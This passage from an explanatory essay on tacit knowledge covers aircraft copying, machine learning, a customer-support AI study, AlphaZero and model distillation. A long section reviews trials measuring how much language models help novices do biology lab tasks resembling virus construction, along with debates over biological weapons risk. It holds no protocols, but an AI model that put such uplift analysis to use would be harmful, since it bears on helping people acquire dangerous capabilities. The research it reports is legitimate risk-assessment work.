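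Horowitz's earlier work and the Gillis' article disagree on several main points, including whether commercial industry helps a copier. The Gillis argue that a stealth coating or a supersonic wind tunnel has little civilian use, so a country cannot acquire the skill by making cars or telephones. However, workers at the joint aircraft factories in China learned careful machining and welding on civilian products, which is evidence that commercial industry does help. Commercial experience could help a country copy a fighter's airframe but help much less with the hottest parts of its engine.

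Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection came from political scientists, who believed that a sufficiently determined country would succeed. He replied that some production methods take long experience to master, no matter how determined the government is. China paid for work on the WS-10 for about 40 years before it got its engine, which supports Gilli on the time required and the objectors on the eventual result.

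### Chinese aircraft by 2026

The Gillis wrote that rising powers could not easily copy foreign weapons and so catch up "at a fraction of the cost and at a fraction of the time", though they did not predict that China would fail. The record since 2019 mostly supports their claim about copying. The WS-15 engine took about three decades to reach flight tests on the J-20 fighter, and China has still not put its planned stealth bomber, the H-20, into service, although the American B-2 first flew in 1989.

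Their more specific doubts have held up less well. They doubted that the J-20's engine problems would be solved quickly, but within about two years Chinese engines were replacing Russian ones. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and in 2025 it launched the naval version by catapult from the aircraft carrier *Fujian*. Two new tailless designs were seen flying in December 2024, and neither is a copy of an aircraft in U.S. service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) concluded that China had been a successful "fast follower" and now led in several military technologies.

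The aircraft's numbers and appearance don't show how good they are. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion piece, suggests that the J-20 may reflect radar about as strongly as the F/A-18 Super Hornet, an American fighter that is not a true stealth design. It also estimates that American F-22s and F-35s would outnumber J-20s four to one. Nobody outside China can properly check the radar claim, because radar cross-sections are secret and depend on the angle and the type of radar. The J-20 has also never fought an American fighter, so there is no combat evidence comparable to the shell counts from Jutland.

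Even a perfect copy of an aircraft would not show how its owners use it. In June 2026 the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published a study of Chinese military writing about American stealth, which it describes as a combination of engineering, mission planning and operational experience. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports the study's finding that Chinese analysts gave too much credit to advanced technology and too little to the way American forces combine stealth with the rest of an air campaign. An American military institute has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, Chinese engineers could have learned about the F-117's coating and shape from the wreckage in Serbia, but nothing about how planners had chosen its route.

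## Machines that learn skills from examples, and Polanyi's paradox

For most of the history of computing, programmers could automate a job only if somebody could state every step. But people do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, and the MIT labour economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) gives the examples of breaking an egg over a mixing bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

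Autor used the paradox to explain which jobs computers had replaced. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work mostly follow rules. The middle-skill occupations that include them fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Computers had much more trouble replacing managers and professionals, who rely on judgement, or cleaners and carers, who adapt to each new room or patient. Autor thought the obstacles to replacing people with skills such as judgement "remain immense", and expected computers to make those skills more valuable. He also expected many middle-skill jobs to survive if they combined technical tasks with dealing with people, as nurse technicians' jobs do.

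### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into "if–then" rules. This sometimes worked. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, and in a blind test, outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's own experts. But the interviews were slow, and programmers called them the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Experts left out what seemed obvious to them and couldn't state rules for some of what they did.

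Autor uses chairs to illustrate the problem. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs lack a back or legs. If the programmer makes those features optional, tables count as chairs. Schoolchildren can tell chairs from tables but cannot give the programmer a rule that works. Adding a rule for each exception raises Ryle's difficulty, because the program then needs further rules about when each exception applies.

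Engineers could sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the machine's surroundings, an approach Autor called environmental control. In warehouses that used the Kiva system, robots carried whole shelves across a level floor to human workers, who picked out the goods.

### Learning from mistakes

In machine learning, people give the computer examples instead of rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced a method in the late 1950s that is simple enough to follow by hand. Imagine pictures made of four squares, two above two, each either dark (1) or light (0). A person marks each picture "yes" or "no" without explaining why. The program multiplies the value *x* of each square by a weight *w* and adds the results:

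$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

Squares 1 and 2 are the top row, and 3 and 4 the bottom row. The program outputs "yes" if *s* is above zero and "no" otherwise. All the weights start at zero. After a wrong "no", the program adds 1 to the weight of every dark square in the picture, and after a wrong "yes", it subtracts 1 from those weights.

| Dark squares | Right answer | *s* | Program's answer | Weights after correction |
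|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both top | Yes | 0 | No | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Top left and both bottom | No | 1 | Yes | 0, 1, −1, −1 |
| Top left | Yes | 0 | No | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After these three mistakes, the program sorts all three pictures correctly. It also sorts new pictures, because *s* now equals the number of dark squares on top minus the number below, so the program answers "yes" exactly when the top is darker. Nobody stated that rule, and the person marking the pictures may not have noticed following it.

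One weighted sum cannot learn every task. Suppose the program should say "yes" to an upright stripe (either column dark) and "no" to a flat one (either row dark). The scores of the two upright stripes add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the scores of the two flat ones. That sum would have to be above zero for the program to say "yes" to both upright stripes, and zero or less for it to say "no" to both flat ones, which is impossible. Modern networks avoid this by passing the results of many sums through a non-linear step and into more sums. Training changes each weight slightly, in the direction that reduces the error. When a language model is trained, nobody has to mark the answers, because the right answer is the next word of the text.

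The example has only four weights, so anyone can read its rule from them, but nobody can read a rule from billions of weights. Autor thought it a "lovely irony" that programmers could not get an explanation from a trained program either.

In 2014 Autor found the results of machine learning inconsistent. He doubted that a program could learn from pictures alone that people make chairs for sitting on, since a traffic cone also looks a little like a seat. Models that accept images can now usually explain why a traffic cone makes a poor seat, and language models can write persuasive paragraphs in seconds, but breaking an egg is harder for a machine.

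### Spreading the habits of good support agents

One of Autor's examples of badly organised work was a technical support agent who knows only what is on the screen. In 2020 a large American software company began giving its support agents an AI tool that showed suggested replies and links to technical documents on their screens. Agents could ignore it. An AI firm had built the tool by training a version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on records of the company's support chats, marked with how quickly and successfully each had ended. The firm gave extra weight to chats by the best agents.

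Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom received the tool. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses. The firm could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months. This let the researchers compare changes in agents' work after they got the tool with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it.

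The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, from about 2 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and the quality of their work declined slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Managers chose who got the tool first, which could bias the comparison. An earlier pilot assigned the tool at random among about 50 agents and gave similar results. However, the researchers lacked data on the pilot's control group, so they used other agents for comparison.

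Several findings suggest that the tool spread the habits of the best agents. The agents with the most to learn gained the most, and weaker agents began to word their chats more like stronger agents did. The best evidence comes from software failures that cut off the suggestions. During these failures, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something. Those who had mostly ignored its advice showed no such improvement. Failures were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. Agents who take advice may also learn faster even without a tool.

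Much of what the agents learned was probably easy to put into words. Top agents, for example, asked more questions before offering a solution. Managers could have taught this, but they often just told agents to reduce their handling time. In Collins's terms, this skill is relational tacit knowledge, and the AI firm captured it without interviewing the best agents. The 15 per cent does not measure tacit knowledge alone, because the tool also helped agents find documents and write better English.

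*Generative AI in Action (2026)*, a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that such a tool can disrupt the work of top performers. In the American study, the best agents copied more suggestions over time, even though their work got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this copying could leave future versions of the model with fewer original solutions to learn from.

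Autor's view of the future has changed since 2014. The subtitle of *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) runs from "unbridled enthusiasm" through "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty". In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, Autor argued that, unlike earlier computers, AI can acquire tacit skills but is less reliable with facts and fixed procedures. He hoped it would let people with moderate training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other expensive experts. The gains of inexperienced support agents fit that hope. But companies now also use much stronger models to answer customers without a human agent, and the study provides no evidence about how this affects the agents.

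### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can also learn from a machine's skill. Google DeepMind gave its chess program AlphaZero the rules but no human games, and it became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. It is the opposite of Ryle's stupid chess player, who could recite every maxim but still played badly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that human experts lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who held or had held world titles.

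AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The program also searches ahead, choosing one line of play and rejecting others. For each candidate idea, the researchers looked for a second list, *v*, that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step *t*:

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} > v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

They preferred lists with few entries other than zero, so that each would capture one idea and little else.

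The researchers kept only the candidate ideas they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it to match the final version's moves, a form of distillation. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27 per cent of the rest because those ideas did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

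| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, provoked a pawn into attacking it, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later come out better after giving up the queen, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

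The grandmasters did better on puzzles for eight of the 13 ideas and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general.

The researchers made AlphaZero's skill only partly explicit. They could store each idea as a list of numbers and use that list to pick good examples, but their method didn't describe the idea in words. They wrote descriptions of some ideas themselves and warned that these descriptions might not fully capture the ideas. The grandmasters learned by studying examples, much as an apprentice does.

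### Whether a model has tacit knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have tacit knowledge, partly because they define it differently. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge if it implicitly represents rules and these affect what it does. A system can perform well without meeting this definition. For example, two programs might sound the same when reading a list of words aloud, though one stores a separate recording of each word and the other has a single component for the sound of each letter. Only the second tacitly knows how to pronounce *b*, because it uses the same component for every word with a *b* and would get all of them wrong if that component broke.

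Davies denied that neural networks could have this kind of structure. Budding argues that language models can, for instance in how they represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Experimenters can look for such a structure by changing part of a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers to differently worded questions changed to match. This is some evidence that the answers had a common cause. But other researchers later found that such edits often fail to change the model's answers about related facts, so the structure may be less tidy than Davies's definition requires.

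Collins asks instead whether a machine can share in the life of a community. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. Their example comes from a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had chosen to ignore a fringe paper. Physicists rarely publish their reasons for ignoring a paper, so a model trained on the literature would have little evidence of what they thought of it.

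This gap is real, but it is in the training data. A model might guess a paper's standing from who cites it, and physicists could record and transcribe the conversations in which they dismiss papers. Collins would presumably answer that the transcripts would soon be out of date. A model with regular access to new conversations could keep up with some of the changes, though nobody would hold it responsible for a bad judgement as they would a colleague.

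Collins also complained in 2024 that language models have "no moral compass", because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. Current models still do this sometimes, although many can now search for sources and check their answers. To find out whether a machine has human common sense, Collins had earlier proposed a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges had five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character. They picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. A five-minute conversation is a much easier test than the one Collins proposed.

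The philosopher Charles Lowney objects to another part of Collins's theory, the claim that if a machine can perform a skill, people can in principle make that skill explicit by analysing how the machine works. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney 2026) argues that a neural network resembles tacit knowing as Polanyi described it. The network combines many small clues into a whole, and the rules people write afterwards fit its workings only roughly.

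The AlphaZero study partly supports both of them. The researchers did extract something from the network, as Collins would expect, but they struggled to put it into words. The weights are hard to classify under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Anyone with the file can store and copy the skill without meeting its makers, as with explicit knowledge, but nobody can learn chess by reading the file.

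### Knowledge that people could simply tell a machine

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, complained in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that learning from examples is wasteful when somebody already knows the rule. He accepted that programmers had to rely on examples for face recognition, because nobody can state how they recognise a face. But he had heard of companies converting their standard procedures into data so that a program could learn the procedures from the data. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching colleagues.

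Kambhampati thought the habit was dangerous as well as slow. He cited a commercial program for detecting skin cancer that could easily mistake harmless moles for cancer if surgeons had made ink marks beside them. As in the four-square example, the program had presumably learned a weight for the ink, since doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them. If anyone had asked, a dermatologist could have warned the programmers about the ink in one sentence.

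His complaint is less pressing for today's language models, because users can give them written instructions, such as a company's procedures, which the models will usually apply without further training. But a model may still overlook an instruction, and in a long document it can be hard to tell which ones it has followed. Some successes of machine learning also depended on explicit knowledge. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, and the support tool linked to the company's manuals.

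### Driving, handling objects and work that nobody records

Driving used to be a favourite example of what computers could not do. According to Lowney, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it required bodily skills that nobody could turn into instructions, while Collins thought driving in traffic required social knowledge. Lowney argues in their defence that they identified important skills, but their predictions were wrong. Waymo now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities, and according to the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

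In 2014 Autor compared the Google car, from which Waymo developed, to a train on invisible tracks, because it relied on detailed maps. The car handed control to a person if it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic. Its need for help with an officer's signals gave Collins some support, because a driver has to work out what another person wants. But this did not show that a computer could never drive in ordinary traffic.

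Machines have made slower progress on manual tasks. Autor wrote in 2014 that no robot could practically replace the people who pick goods from warehouse shelves. In May 2025 Amazon announced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its workers'. People still had to handle the rest. A warehouse is also more orderly than a kitchen, so Vulcan is partly another case of environmental control.

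One reason for the slower progress is a shortage of examples. People have written an enormous amount of text, but almost nobody has recorded the pressure of their fingertips. A video of Checkhov greasing a silk thread would show his movements but not how the thread felt. Robot makers can collect such data by having people guide a robot's arms, which takes a person's time for every example, or they can let the robot practise in a simulation. Simulations work best where engineers already understand the physics, and they may not understand how greasy thread behaves against sapphire.

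The support study shows a milder version of the same limit in office work. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by about 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the rarest. When the model had too few past chats on a topic, it made no suggestion. Customer support is an unusually favourable case because the company had a transcript of every conversation and a measure of how it ended. Most laboratories and workshops don't keep such complete records, so trials of language models with novices in a biology laboratory are a harder test.

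A model trained on the old Fogbank records could not have learned from them that the impurity mattered, because nobody had written it down. It might have suggested impurities as the cause from its general knowledge of chemistry, but staff would still have had to run the experiments. AlphaZero needed no human records because it could play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one. By contrast, a turbine blade may have to run for hundreds of hours before anyone learns whether a change in its heat treatment was a mistake.

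## Novices with language models in a biology laboratory

A beginner in a biology laboratory has to carry out a language model's advice by hand and may not learn for days whether it worked, whereas a support agent can send a suggestion they like straight to the customer. Biosecurity researchers want to know how much models help such beginners, because weapons programmes with money and documents often lacked skilled people. They use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than with only ordinary means such as the internet.

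### Eight weeks without a teacher

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of uplift from large language models (LLMs) in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

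Seventy-seven of the novices, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The filters that normally block dangerous biological questions were off.

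The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks resembled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers told them what to produce but gave them no method. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

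The main measure of success, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The figures for the separate tasks come partly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with models and internet | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
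| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people in the model group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than that of the group without models.

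The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where more of the model group succeeded, and did so about six days earlier. If models made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of the other group, a lead that chance alone would produce only 2.5 per cent of the time. But this was one of several comparisons, and at least one of them was fairly likely to favour the model group by chance.

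### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models didn't help.

The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If their statistical assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28 per cent would succeed with models, and the two ends of the range imply about 15 and 52 per cent.

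So the trial is compatible with models slightly lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it, but is hard to reconcile with a fivefold or tenfold gain. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They added this analysis after the planned comparisons, so it deserves less weight than those do.

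Final success rates also omit partial progress, since someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never began. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Partial progress matters for judging risk because the eight-week limit was arbitrary, and someone who had done most of a task might finish it with more time.

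The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes the fifth step has completed the first four. A group in which more people get started can therefore lead at every step, and more of the model group did get started. An analysis that treated each person's furthest step as a single result gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

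### YouTube and the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

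Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text does. Collins, in his sapphire study, called this kind of knowledge ostensive. But millions of people can watch a demonstration on video without meeting the person who made it. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells this way, with no teacher. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed, because biologists traditionally learn this work from a mentor. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, attributes laboratory skills to hands-on mentorship. That is probably how most biologists learned them, but the trial shows that people can learn at least one such skill without a mentor.

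### Bad advice

The participants did much worse at assembling DNA. Before starting the lab work, they had to work out at a computer which of the supplied pieces would fit together and by what method. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where the model group had gone wrong. Their team came from RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

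Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked in their final attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). The lower figure had made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

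The models had often given wrong advice, and the novices had no way to tell. These participants lacked explicit knowledge that an expert could have written down in a line or two. The higher figure may slightly overstate the novices' practical skill, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful workers. Even with a sound plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical difficulties remained.

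The reanalysis makes the trial a less reliable guide to the present. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. If so, bad advice is already a smaller barrier for novices, but their lack of manual skill may hold them back about as much as it did in 2025.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory also ran a trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a routine exercise that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, while the other five had only the internet.

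Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the model group about 26 per cent of the time. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes with wording a prompt, so participants could draw on more than their assigned resources. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend that such small trials focus on observing how people use the models.

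In early sessions, the researchers observed that a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Instructions for a typical machine don't help someone using a different one. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, but its long, detailed answers slowed people down.

### Answering questions and doing the work

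The results are very different when novices only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks that involved programming, split into one group with models and one without.

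Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, though the experts, who could use the internet, had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices were probably discarding good answers or asking the models poor questions.

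The models were mostly from the same generation as in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Better models therefore cannot explain why uplift was about fourfold on computer tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The participants and the measures of success also differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

Part of the reason is that the expert who wrote an exam question has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and decide which details to mention, and the model can't respond to a mistake that nobody has mentioned. The builders of the TEA laser had the same trouble when they visited other laboratories.

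Laboratory work also strings many steps together. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a novice gets each right nine times out of ten. The chance of getting through all of them at the first attempt is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a model halves the errors at the three steps that are easiest to describe in words, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{3}\times 0.9^{7} \approx 0.41$$

A large improvement at those three steps raises the chance of success only modestly. But if the model halves the errors at all ten steps, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Uplift in the laboratory could therefore grow quickly once models help with most of the steps rather than a few.

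Experts did not foresee how large the gap would be. Before the Active Site result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. There were too few of them to be sure that they were worse than the others, but the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed had been overconfident in the same way.

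### Whether missing skill is a safeguard

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They discuss an attacker who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb, and they identify elements of technical success that a model can put into words. They also held long conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person to a weapon.

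That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Conversations show what a model can describe when experts ask the questions and check the answers, but most of the beginners who were given newer models in the Active Site trial failed. The bomb-maker is also a weak example for biology, because he worked in chemistry, where Danzig thought recipes were more useful. But he had no teacher, so his case does show that a determined amateur can acquire some dangerous skills alone.

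In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to using "tacit knowledge" to cover everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the hardest kinds of judgement take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

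The cell-growing results support their view that people pick up basic skills quickly. Their point that many students and amateurs do laboratory work is less convincing, because most students have someone to correct them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article for a Georgetown University journal. She writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to make biological weapons easy to produce, and that AI is the latest. She argues that a model's instructions only add explicit knowledge. They don't give the user manual skill, they need adapting to local equipment and materials, and a beginner can't tell good advice from bad.

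Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis supports her last point, since many novices in the trial followed bad advice without realising. It also shows how that protection could disappear, because being unable to check advice matters only when the advice is wrong, and the advice is getting better. The difficulty of adapting instructions should last longer, although a model that can see the equipment may help with that too.

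Her stronger argument, which she also makes in her work on past programmes, is that growing an organism is only an early stage of making a weapon and that the later stages take teams of different specialists. No trial of individual novices can test this. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and its participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Its low success rates therefore don't show how well a model could help a group organise itself, and its cell-growing results don't show that a lone beginner could complete the later stages.

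Much of the disagreement arises because Jia and colleagues worry about one person causing harm by the simplest means, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries about a weapon that works reliably on a large scale. Both could be right. To rely on inexperience as a safeguard, a government would have to rule out the first danger as well as the second, and the evidence from 2025 is too limited for that.

### Newer models and experienced users

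Both laboratory trials used models that are well out of date in late 2026. Companies released four new leading models during the Active Site trial, according to Luca Righetti, who helped run it and wrote about it for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti would like to see a trial like it about every six months. He also wants trials with expert teams, which are harder to arrange because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

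Predictions for a repeat with 2026 models differ. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median of 7 per cent for novices completing the core tasks with models in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues, who had the advantage of seeing exactly which mistakes the old models made, think a new trial could find greater uplift.

Tests on laboratory records suggest that newer models are still much better at some parts of the work than others. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had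 the relevant knowledge. Ryle's chess player similarly knew the maxims but had difficulty applying them. The marking may be a little harsh, since it follows the laboratory's decision and another choice might have been just as good.

In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 routine tasks that test AI agents on reading raw laboratory evidence. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, whereas earlier tests used charts and pictures that scientists had selected for publication. This selection is also a problem for anyone who learns biology from journals.

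Experienced scientists also seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. One reason, according to Zitnik (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, is that a program can check a mathematical idea at almost no cost, while a biological test is slow, expensive and often only partly informative.

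### Robots that do the handwork

A laboratory can also try to avoid the need for manual skill by using a robot to dispense liquids. The robot does this the same way every time, and another laboratory with the same robot can copy its control program. This is black-boxing, as with the machines that copy DNA. Until recently, though, somebody had to write a program for each new experiment, which takes a different kind of skill.

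Language models can now do some of that programming. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and the instruments during the experiments. In one run it also labelled the reference pictures for its own program for reading a display, which is a more promising way to deal with unfamiliar equipment than guessing where the buttons are. The robot did part of the handwork, but experienced researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each criterion had been met.

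## Training a model on another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. This is a little like an apprenticeship, because the student gets many examples of skilled work but no account of the rules behind it. The developers may not know those rules either, so a skill can pass from one model to another without anyone stating it.

### Learning from probabilities

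A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it deals in tokens, which can be parts of words.) To distil a model, developers give the same passage to the teacher and the student, compare their probabilities, and adjust the student's weights slightly to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. They repeat this for a very large number of passages. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

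$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each possible word and *q* is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree on every word.

Suppose the passage is "Take this tablet with" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| food | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| coffee | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

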